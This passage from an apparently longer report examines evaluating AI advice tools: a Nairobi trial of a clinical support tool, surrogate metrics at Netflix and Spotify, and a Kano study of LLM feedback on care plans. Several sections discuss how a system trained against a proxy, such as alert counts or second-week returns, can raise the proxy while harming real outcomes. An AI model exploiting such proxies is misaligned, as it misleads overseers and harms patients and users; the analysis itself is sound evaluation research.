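The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. Readers could therefore get opposite impressions of the trial. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates.

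The adjusted figure comes from a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta T_j + u_j + v_k$$

where $p$ is the probability of failure for a patient who sees officer $j$ at clinic $k$, and $T_j$ is 1 if that officer has the tool and 0 if not. The terms $u_j$ and $v_k$ let each officer and each clinic have a higher or lower failure rate than average. The odds ratio is $e^\beta$, so 0.77 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about −0.26.

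The clinic term matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic in the trial, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Imbalances like these can arise by chance when each clinic has about six officers with different caseloads.

Suppose the tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth at two clinics, from 3.0% to 2.4% at the first and from 1.0% to 0.8% at the second. If 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with the tool attend the first clinic, and 3,000 of the 4,000 without it attend the second, there will be 80 failures with the tool and 60 without. The tool will look harmful overall even though it helps at both clinics.

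Something similar probably happened in Nairobi, since the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics. The adjustment also can't compare the same officer across groups, because every officer stayed in one group throughout.

Randomization is the best available method of attribution, but the direction of the result here still depended on the choice of analysis. A developer comparing two versions of an advice system could easily make the same mistake. If the better version happened to serve the clinics with sicker patients, raw success rates would favour the worse one. The developer can correct this by adjusting for the clinic, but only if someone recorded it.

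### How many patients a trial would need

The main difficulty in this case is that treatment failures are rare. Of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, 9,151 had none. A reward based on failure would give all of those visits the same value, whether the advice had helped, the officer had ignored it, or the patient had a cold that would have cleared up anyway. Delay is a smaller problem, since each outcome arrives within two weeks.

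Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. This requires about 2,300 patients per group under the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so another patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of a different one. The team therefore multiplied the sample by 1.5, allowed for 10% of patients dropping out, and set a target of 9,000 visits.

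Halving failures is a lot to expect from a program that comments on notes. If the tool instead reduces them from 2.0% to 1.8%, the number needed in each group is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.018 \times 0.982}{0.002^2} \approx 73{,}000$$

With the same allowance for clustering, this becomes about 110,000 per group, or 220,000 in all. The trial enrolled its patients in 86 days. At that pace, enrolling 220,000 would take more than five years, and by then the model under test would be long out of date. Rare outcomes can therefore cause long delays even when each result arrives quickly.

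Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. This figure and its assumptions do not appear in the trial paper. The paper's closest estimate is that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. That estimate is based on simulations that two outside academics ran when the team considered adding serious adverse events, meaning hospitalizations and deaths, as a main outcome. These events are much rarer than treatment failures, with only 33 during the trial, including six deaths.

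One set of assumptions does reproduce Mateen's number. A trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.75%, with the same 1.5 allowance for clustering and none for dropouts, would need about 139,000 patients. Other combinations of outcome and effect give similar totals, so he may have used different assumptions.

If the tool reduces failures by as much as the adjusted estimate suggests, the required trial is much smaller. An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower a 2.0% failure rate to about 1.55%, which a trial of roughly 40,000 patients could detect. Agweyu and colleagues attribute their imprecision to having designed the trial for a larger effect and to a lower event rate than they expected. The first explanation is more convincing, because the failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed in planning.

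### What improved and what did not

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physician panel rate the notes from 2,000 visits. According to the University of Birmingham, the raters did not know whether the officer had used AI. The ratings clearly favoured the tool, unlike most of the other measures:

| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
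| Higher rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Higher rating for completeness of the note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

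For the ratings, an odds ratio above 1 favours the tool. A ratio of 1.74 implies that if half of the diagnoses made without the tool earned a given rating or better, about 64% of those made with it would.

Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% of the patients surveyed thought the visit was the right length.

The trial also tracked "sentinel conditions", common problems for which the record shows fairly clearly whether the officer did the right thing. None of these measures clearly improved. Some covered too few patients to be informative. Only 59 patients, for example, received malaria drugs. The hypertension result is more informative because it covers nearly 5,600 adults. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of the adults they saw, and officers without it in 5.5%, so a large improvement is unlikely.

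Officers with the tool also classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues conjecture that this may be because the model had already identified some of those patients as diabetic.

The tool did appear to change antibiotic prescriptions. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower after adjustment, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run. The team chose this analysis after the trial and did not correct for testing several kinds of drug, so the finding needs confirmation.

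### The earlier study

Korom and colleagues had already compared Penda officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for that trial but had no role in the analysis.

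Detecting an effect from ratings takes far fewer visits because the raters found errors often. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Ignoring clustering, detecting a difference of that size takes about 750 visits per group, compared with 73,000 for a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8%.

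Error rates that high also raise doubts about the measure. *Editor's Pick*, a review from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the unusual baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported gains. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

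Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with two of OpenAI's own models. Treatment errors were 22% lower with the tool in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% lower in o3's, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The models may have rated more consistently than the physicians, or they may have been biased toward notes that a related model had influenced. A developer who used such a model to supply rewards would need to know which explanation is correct.

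In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

### What officers did with red alerts

AI Consult can help a patient only if the officer acts on it. In the 2026 trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of those the officer had followed some or all of the advice.

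Partial adherence makes it hard to reward the right recommendations. Suppose a red alert recommends repeating a blood test, dropping an antibiotic and arranging a follow-up visit. The officer drops the antibiotic but ignores the rest, and the patient recovers. A reward for recovery reinforces all three recommendations, although two of them could not have affected the result. To separate them, a developer would have to record which ones the officer carried out, and would still not know why she chose them.

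A reward based on survival can also penalize correct advice. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients in the 2025 study died whose deaths might have been prevented if officers had followed the alerts. In one case, the officer had ignored several red alerts. Such a reward would have made the model less likely to give those warnings again.

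Incomplete adherence also shrinks the effect a trial can measure. If partly following an alert brings half the benefit and ignoring it brings none, the average patient gets about 48% of the full benefit, and the required sample size more than quadruples.

Penda measured how officers responded to alerts without waiting for patients to recover. Its managers calculated how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. They showed each officer how she compared with her colleagues and offered coaching. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others, whose notes the model checked without showing them its responses.

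This process measure is convenient as a reward because it is available at the end of every visit. It also has some connection with quality, since the physician raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. But a model trained to lower the rate could give fewer red alerts, and an officer could clear an alert by entering false information. For instance, Penda set the tool to show red when vital signs are missing, and the model can't distinguish a measured pulse from a made-up one.

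### A small benefit or better notes

The trial's results are consistent with a real benefit that was too small to detect. Most primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, so even much better decisions may prevent few treatment failures. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the failure rate would go from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect that difference.

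Several features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same clinics, so some of the officers without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it. During that rollout, officers with AI Consult had started to avoid red alerts before seeing them, and the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If they had learned better habits, those assigned to the comparison group would have brought them along.

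The 14-day limit may also have excluded some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. If the cold had cleared up within two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

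The other possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Physicians in both studies rated what officers had written, and the record system let officers copy text from AI Consult into their notes. Copied text can make a note more complete without changing how the officer examined the patient. Hiding the officer's group from the raters does not remove this effect, because the copied text is still in the note. In the 2025 study, the largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, and a written history is easier to improve without better care than a prescription. The lack of clear improvement in the sentinel conditions also supports this explanation.

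But in these clinics a change to the notes can also change care, because officers use the record system to order drugs and tests. When an officer removes an antibiotic from the medications field before the patient reaches the pharmacy, the patient does not get it. The ratings of treatment plans are therefore better evidence of improved care than the ratings of histories, and the lower spending on antibiotics somewhat supports the treatment ratings. Most likely, officers made somewhat better decisions, the ratings exaggerate the improvement, and the benefit to patients within two weeks was small.

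Researchers could measure care separately from documentation by sending trained actors to the clinics with rehearsed symptoms. The actors would record what the officer asked, examined and prescribed, so copied text could not raise the score. If the tool changes treatment as much as the 2025 ratings suggest, about 750 visits with it and 750 without it should be enough to detect the difference, plus some extra visits to allow for clustering.

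## Online services: short-term measures for long-term results

The Nairobi trial enrolled fewer than 10,000 patients, too few to detect a small benefit. A large online service can put millions of users into an experiment and detect much smaller effects, but it still has to wait for long-term effects to appear. Suppose a streaming company wants to know whether a new recommendation system will keep more people subscribed six months from now. Its engineers will have another version ready in two weeks, and the company has to decide on this one by then.

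Services make such decisions with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It estimates that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. Random assignment solves the attribution problem for anything measured during the test, but it does not show what an effect seen in the first two weeks implies for the sixth month.

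### When a surrogate is valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate $S$ is valid for the effect of a treatment $A$ on an outcome $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$$

This means that among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment. The treatment must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If the new recommendations keep people subscribed only by getting them to watch more often in the first two weeks, two people who watched equally often in that time have the same chance of staying, whichever version they used.

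The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning against assuming this. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo. They must have harmed patients in some way that the count of irregular beats did not measure. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

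A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule the paradox out. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct an example in which

$$S = A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_S, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y$$

Here $X$ is a characteristic that half the people have, such as good general health, and the last terms are random noise. Treatment raises the surrogate by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for everyone. When half the people get the treatment, the correlation between $S$ and $Y$ is $(\alpha^2-1)/(\alpha^2+5)$. If $\alpha$ is 10, the correlation is 0.94 because healthy people do well on both measures, even though the treatment makes everyone's outcome worse.

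### The surrogate index

A single short-term measure is unlikely to carry a treatment's whole effect. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed combining several measures into a surrogate index, which works in three steps:

1. In old data that include the long-term outcome, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures and from facts known before the treatment.
2. In the new experiment, collect the same short-term measures and use the model to predict each user's outcome.
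3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing unrecorded influences who gets the treatment, which random assignment guarantees. The second is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the short-term measures together. The third, comparability, is that the short-term measures predict the outcome the same way in the old data as in the new experiment.

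Suppose the streaming company records whether each user returned in the second week ($R$) and whether she finished a series ($F$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In last year's data, the chance of still subscribing after six months was

$$\hat{\mu} = 0.40 + 0.20\,R + 0.30\,F$$

In the new test, 50% of the control group return and 30% finish a series, so their predicted retention is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.09, or 59%. With the new recommendations, 60% return and 35% finish a series, for a predicted retention of 62.5%. After two weeks, the company can estimate that the new recommendations raise retention by 3.5 percentage points.

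Now suppose the new system fills the home page with sensational shows that people watch and later regret. This drives away 5% of users, but neither short-term measure detects the loss. The true effect is a loss of 1.5 points, but the index still shows a gain of 3.5. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows that when the model correctly estimates the surrogate's own effect, the error equals the entire effect that bypasses the surrogate. Fitting the model on early results from the same experiment hardly helps, and in one of the paper's main simulated settings it would remove less than 1% of this error.

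The index can fail even when nothing bypasses the surrogate. Chen gives an example in which a hidden factor $U$, which could be a user's free time, raises both measures:

$$S = A + U, \qquad Y = S + U$$

In data from before the treatment existed, $A$ is 0, so $S$ equals $U$ and $Y$ is exactly twice $S$. The model learns to predict 2 units of $Y$ for each unit of $S$. But the treatment raises $S$ by 1 without giving anyone more free time, so $Y$ rises by only 1 and the index estimates twice the true effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding, combined with real harm, can produce a rise in short-term engagement and a fall in retention.

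### Two weeks or two months at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from the method with later results for 1,098 test versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They predicted a measure's daily average for each user over 63 days from its values on each of the first 14 days. They call this an auto-surrogate because the surrogate is an early version of the outcome itself.

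The two-week predictions and the two-month results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But a method that always reported no clear effect would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not statistically significant. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 86.5% of the two-week estimates were not significant, and the difference between 86.5% and 79% means the two methods could agree on at most 92.5% of versions.

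Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after two months and none had significant harm. They included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit, so Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good versions as it does with the slower tests. Cutting the test period to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. The case for faster tests is therefore good if extra experiments take few resources and Netflix has enough good ideas to test.

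But the comparison favours the index because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. An effect that vanished on day 15 would still appear in the average at two-ninths of its original size. Also, 63 days is a short time to judge whether people stay subscribed.

Netflix has since chosen a short-term measure based on the decisions it leads to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much different rules for deciding what to launch would have added to its main long-term metric. A new combination of short-term measures did better than the old one, and Netflix had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

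### When early results reverse

Experts at the industry workshop mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. They also found it hard to improve on the simple early version of the long-term metric. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases that involve quality:

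| Service and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed most quality terms from its ranking for some users | Impressions rose about 0.4% in a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
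| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

In these cases, people responded to the content immediately but took months to change how much they used the service. Advice may well be one of the exceptions, since users can take a long time to find out that an adviser is unreliable. The workshop paper notes that tests of changes to chatbots, such as an adjustment to the language model, may have a similar measurement problem.

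It is also uncertain whether reversals are rare. There is little systematic public evidence, and platforms tend to stop tests early when the effects look very large in either direction, so the tests that run long enough to reveal a reversal are not a typical sample.

Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, in which users' free time and enthusiasm drive both early and late engagement. Learning from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few platforms have a large, representative collection. Even a large collection can mislead, because a group that happens to get slightly keener users will have higher short-term and long-term results if the tested change had no effect. Analysts can remove this false link by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two and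 relating the short-term effect in one half to the long-term effect in the other.

Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate because a new algorithm keeps affecting users after the test ends, and no first-week measurement can capture those later effects. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for learning or checking a surrogate. Even a few such experiments are valuable for checking.

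### Noisy measures and hidden errors

Short-term measures also vary by accident. A devoted subscriber may not return in the second week because she is on holiday. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a hidden state, such as satisfaction with the service, carries the whole effect of the treatment and that each short-term measure is a noisy reading of it. With $k$ equally noisy measures, the share of the true effect that the estimate recovers is

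$$\frac{k\sigma_S^2}{k\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the noise in each measure. If the noise variance is four times as large, one measure recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50% and 36 recover 90%.

Fitting a model to that many overlapping measures gives unstable weights, so Lal and colleagues use methods such as ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. In their simulations, these methods clearly beat the common practice of keeping only the measures most correlated with the outcome. The benefit of adding measures depends on their errors being independent. If sensational shows inflate clicks, viewing time and return visits together, averaging the three will not remove the inflation.

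Companies often will not notice when a surrogate has failed. Chen tested this on an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for such errors flagged a problem in 11% of the random splits of the data. The check did detect the problem in a larger experiment with 14 million users.

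In one of his simulations, Chen found a range of errors large enough to make the confidence interval unreliable but too small to detect in most datasets. With 10,000 users, errors fall in this range when 9% to 37% of the treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate. With 100,000 users, the range is 3% to 16%. A larger experiment detects smaller errors, but its confidence intervals are also narrower, so smaller errors can make them unreliable.

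When some long-term outcomes have already arrived, a company can use them to correct the predictions. One method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the effect as

$$\hat{\tau} = \hat{\tau}_{\text{known}} + \lambda\,(\hat{\tau}^{\text{pred}}_{\text{all}} - \hat{\tau}^{\text{pred}}_{\text{known}})$$

The first term is the actual effect among users whose outcomes are known. The terms in brackets are the predicted effects among all users and among those with known outcomes, and $\lambda$ controls the weight given to the predictions. In the streaming example, the predicted effect is a gain of 3.5 points in both groups, so the bracket is zero and the estimate is the actual loss of 1.5 points, apart from sampling error.

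This protection reduces precision. When the surrogate was valid and 5% to 20% of outcomes were known, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by a factor of 2.9 to 5.5 compared with using the known outcomes alone, while prediction-powered inference reduced it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The correction also assumes that users with known outcomes are a random sample, which can fail if earlier users differ from later ones. Chen still recommends prediction-powered inference as the main analysis when outcomes arrive at random and in sufficient numbers, with the surrogate index as a secondary check.

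### Updating the estimate each day at Spotify

The methods so far estimate the effect of one change after a fixed period. A recommender has to choose every day what to show, and it has no long-term results for a new podcast. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify deals with this. In machine learning, a bandit is a program that learns which option is best by trying options and using the results. Here the reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show during the 60 days after discovering it.

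The program uses data from older shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. Each day, it then updates its estimate of a new show's 60-day total. Suppose listeners play a typical show on an average of 3 days out of 60, this average varies between shows with a standard deviation of 1 day, and early listening has a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day total. If a new show's early listening is one standard deviation above average, and enough people have tried it to be sure of that, the estimate rises to 3.8 days. The uncertainty in the estimate, measured as a standard deviation, falls from 1 day to 0.6 and keeps falling as more days of data come in.

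The program uses this uncertainty to choose which show to recommend. In a method called Thompson sampling, it draws a plausible value for each show from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with few listeners sometimes gets a high draw, so the program can still recommend it after a poor start.

The team compared the impatient bandit with two simpler programs in simulations based on 8.77 million listening records. One waited 60 days for each reward, and the other used only whether the listener came back on the second day. The team measured regret, the listening lost compared with always recommending the best show. Regret leveled off for every program except the one that used second-day returns. The impatient bandit did almost as well as a hypothetical program that receives all 60 days of data at once. When new shows kept replacing old ones, its regret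 was less than half that of either simpler program.

Most of the benefit came from data on older shows. Without it, the impatient bandit did about as badly as the program that waited. A developer with no record of how similar advice turned out would therefore gain little from partial results.

Spotify then ran an A/B test over two months with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison system gave every new show the same default score until 60-day results arrived. The team reports substantial improvements, and Spotify adopted the method. The tested version did not explore deliberately, so the test is stronger evidence for the daily updating than for the Thompson sampling.

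### From measuring effects to choosing actions

Many systems have to decide who should get a treatment, and this requires a better surrogate than estimating the average effect does. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared targeting rules learned from different measures of revenue. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. The surrogate index was more useful, and after the first month its estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues add that rules based on the index and on the true outcome gave similar results, but the comparison had little statistical power.

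A surrogate can have the right sign for every person and still choose the wrong people. Xu, Mao and colleagues show this with a limited budget. Suppose a company can offer a discount to half of its customers, who are evenly split between new and long-standing ones:

| Customers | Effect on early purchases | Effect on long-term purchases |
|---|---|---|
| New | +5 | +1 |
| Long-standing | +3 | +3 |

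The discount helps everyone on both measures, so the surrogate, early purchases, would correctly support offering it to everybody. But a rule that uses early purchases to choose who gets the discount gives it to new customers, for an average long-term gain of 1 per discount. Choosing customers at random would gain 2, and choosing long-standing customers would gain 3.

Xu, Mao and colleagues suggest judging a surrogate by the treatment rule it produces. They measure how much worse outcomes are under that rule than under the best rule, and how much better they are than when nobody is treated and when people are treated at random. These comparisons require data on the true outcome, but the outcome and surrogate data can come from different groups of people. For a system that advises individuals, this is a better test than a correlation or an average effect, because such a system is meant to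 treat different people differently.

### Paying for some of the true outcomes

Sometimes a service can pay to learn the true outcome. A health app, for example, can record a user's activity automatically but has to pay for a follow-up interview to learn about her health. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the surrogate to decide when to pay. They argue that a true outcome is worth buying when the policies being compared would have chosen different actions and the surrogate leaves the outcome uncertain. If either condition fails, knowing the outcome does little to show which policy is better.

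The program predicts the outcome $h$ from the surrogate and buys the true outcome $Y$ with probability $\rho$. Its feedback is

$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}(Y - h)$$

where $Q$ is 1 if it buys the outcome and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the true outcome is 0.2 and the probability of buying is 25%. The feedback is 0.6 without a purchase and 0.6 − 4 × 0.4, or −1.0, with one. The average is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.2, which is the true value. A poor surrogate therefore makes the feedback noisier but leaves its average correct.

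Observing the surrogate before paying for an interview can greatly reduce the number of good outcomes lost. Suppose the app chooses between two messages, only 1% of users open either one, and one interview with a user who opened a message is enough to show which message is better. The budget allows ten interviews for 10,000 users. If the app selects people to interview before there is data on who opened the message, there is a 90% chance that all ten interviews will be useless. According to Lee and Kosorok's bound, the expected loss is then at least 45 good outcomes in the worse of the two possible cases. If the app waits for someone to open a message and interviews that person, the expected loss is about half of one good outcome.

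Knowing who opened the message shows only whose outcome would be informative, not which message is better. A decision-support system could use a record of who followed the advice in the same way. However, the method addresses costly outcomes more than slow ones, since the program learns each outcome it buys before making its next decision.

### Training against a surrogate

A surrogate that works well for measurement can fail as a reward. Netflix's engineers designed new versions for many reasons and then used the index to compare them. A system in training searches for whatever raises the index, including changes no engineer would have proposed. One workshop participant described a hypothetical platform that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, so it starts sending notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but the reason it used to predict engagement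 on day 60 would be gone.

The streaming company's index adds 0.20 to its retention estimate for a user who returns in the second week. Suppose that better recommendations raise both estimated and actual retention by 3.5 points. Suppose also that constant reminders bring back an extra 30% of users in the second week, which adds 6 points to the estimate, but annoy enough people to lower actual retention by 2 points. A system that has to choose between the two will learn to send reminders. The company could not have discovered this problem from even a long record of accurate estimates for changes to recommendations, because none of those tests involved reminders. Lactate and organ-failure scores carry the same risk when used as rewards in sepsis care.

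A surrogate index may overrate some changes and underrate others. These errors may roughly cancel across a set of ordinary tests, but a system trained to maximise the index will tend to find the overrated changes, and more training gives it more chances to do so.

A developer can still train on a surrogate if true outcomes keep correcting it. At Spotify, the 60-day totals eventually replace the early estimates, so a show that attracts listeners for a week and then loses them does not keep its high score. Where outcomes take years, the developer can keep a random group of users on the old system and compare the two groups later. It can also collect true outcomes in cases where the trained system's advice differs from the old one's, because the old data cover those cases least.

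## Kano clinics: expert ratings that disagree

The physicians who rated the Nairobi notes never met the patients, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care. A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, also used physicians who had examined the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that these physicians saw little of the improvement that other physicians found in the notes.

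### Two plans for every patient

The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics between 30 January and 26 May 2025. The health workers had a three-year diploma in community health. In rural public clinics, people with this training are sometimes the main provider of care. Each visit had five steps:

1. A health worker interviewed and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with diagnoses, tests and prescriptions.
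2. The software sent the note to a language model with instructions to respond as a senior physician. The worker read the feedback and could revise the plan.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently, wrote her own plan and treated the patient.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them.
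5. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which one followed the feedback.

The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as a September 2024 version of o1-mini.

The health workers did not treat any patients, so neither of their plans had an outcome. In a presentation with the same title as the registration, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain that they compared two plans for the same patient because effects on health outcomes are almost always small. A rater can judge both plans even though a patient can receive only one, and comparing them for the same patient removes the variation between patients. The standard error for the share of plans containing an error was 4.5 percentage points when the team compared assisted plans for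 some patients with unassisted plans for others, and 1.6 points when they compared both plans for each patient. Without the pairing, they would have needed about eight times as many patients to get the same precision.

Until 25 February, a software fault always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. The team discarded the ratings from those visits, which left 491 visits. Most of the rating results cover 450 of them. Discarding the ratings was necessary because physicians judged the plan they saw first more harshly. They were 7.2 percentage points less likely to rate it the less harmful plan, an effect more than twice as large as that of the feedback.

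Physicians also estimated how much healthy time a patient would lose by receiving the worker's plan instead of the physician's. The adult scale ran from zero to 23 years and included reference errors, such as giving an unnecessary antibiotic for a viral cold (a loss of two and a half hours) and failing to treat uncomplicated malaria (nine weeks).

### Reading the notes and meeting the patient

The feedback changed diagnoses in 41% of notes, test orders in 33% and prescriptions in 54%. Health workers said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported a medical error by the model in 0.5% of visits, but 10 of 18 agreed in a later survey that it sometimes made errors. They had to explain any error they reported during a visit, which may have discouraged reporting.

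The on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the unassisted plans, so there was much room for improvement. Feedback reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. It did reduce the share of plans that lacked a needed medication by 2.5 points, from 38%, and the share that lacked needed care instructions by 2.2 points, from 41%. It had no measurable effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses, and the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

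Comparing the workers' plans with the physicians' own plans gave a similar result. Before feedback, 66% of the workers' plans lacked at least one treatment the physician prescribed, and 73% lacked at least one of the physician's diagnoses. Feedback lowered the first share by 1.4 percentage points and the second by 0.2.

Three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine then reviewed notes for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers per patient. They did not know which plan followed the feedback either. The table gives the change after feedback in percentage points:

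| Judgement of the plan | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, the 59 patients | Academic physicians, the 59 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | −0.9 | −3.6 | −15.8 |
| Would cause short-term harm | −1.8 | −5.0 | −12.5 |
| Risks long-term harm | −0.9 | −6.5 | −8.4 |
| Less harmful than the other plan | +2.8 | −7.1 | +25.4 |

All four changes in the academic ratings are statistically significant, and none in the on-site ratings are. The team chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. These patients therefore do not represent the others, but their ratings can still be used to compare the two groups of raters. The 32.5-point gap in the last row is about 2.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in the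 first row is less certain.

The two groups also disagreed about individual patients. The on-site physician's agreement with the two academic reviewers was barely above chance on short-term harm (kappa of 0.06 and 0.03) and higher on which plan was better (0.20 and 0.29).

### What a record leaves out

A reviewer can check from a record whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms and the drugs fit the diagnosis, but not whether the worker asked the right questions. Suppose a woman says she is tired, and the worker records only that, diagnoses overwork and recommends rest. After feedback, the worker might add advice about sleep and a date for a return visit, which makes the note more complete. A physician who asks about bleeding and learns that it has been heavy for months will find both the original and revised plans poor, because neither includes a test for anemia. A reviewer who sees only the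 worker's note has no reason to suspect the bleeding.

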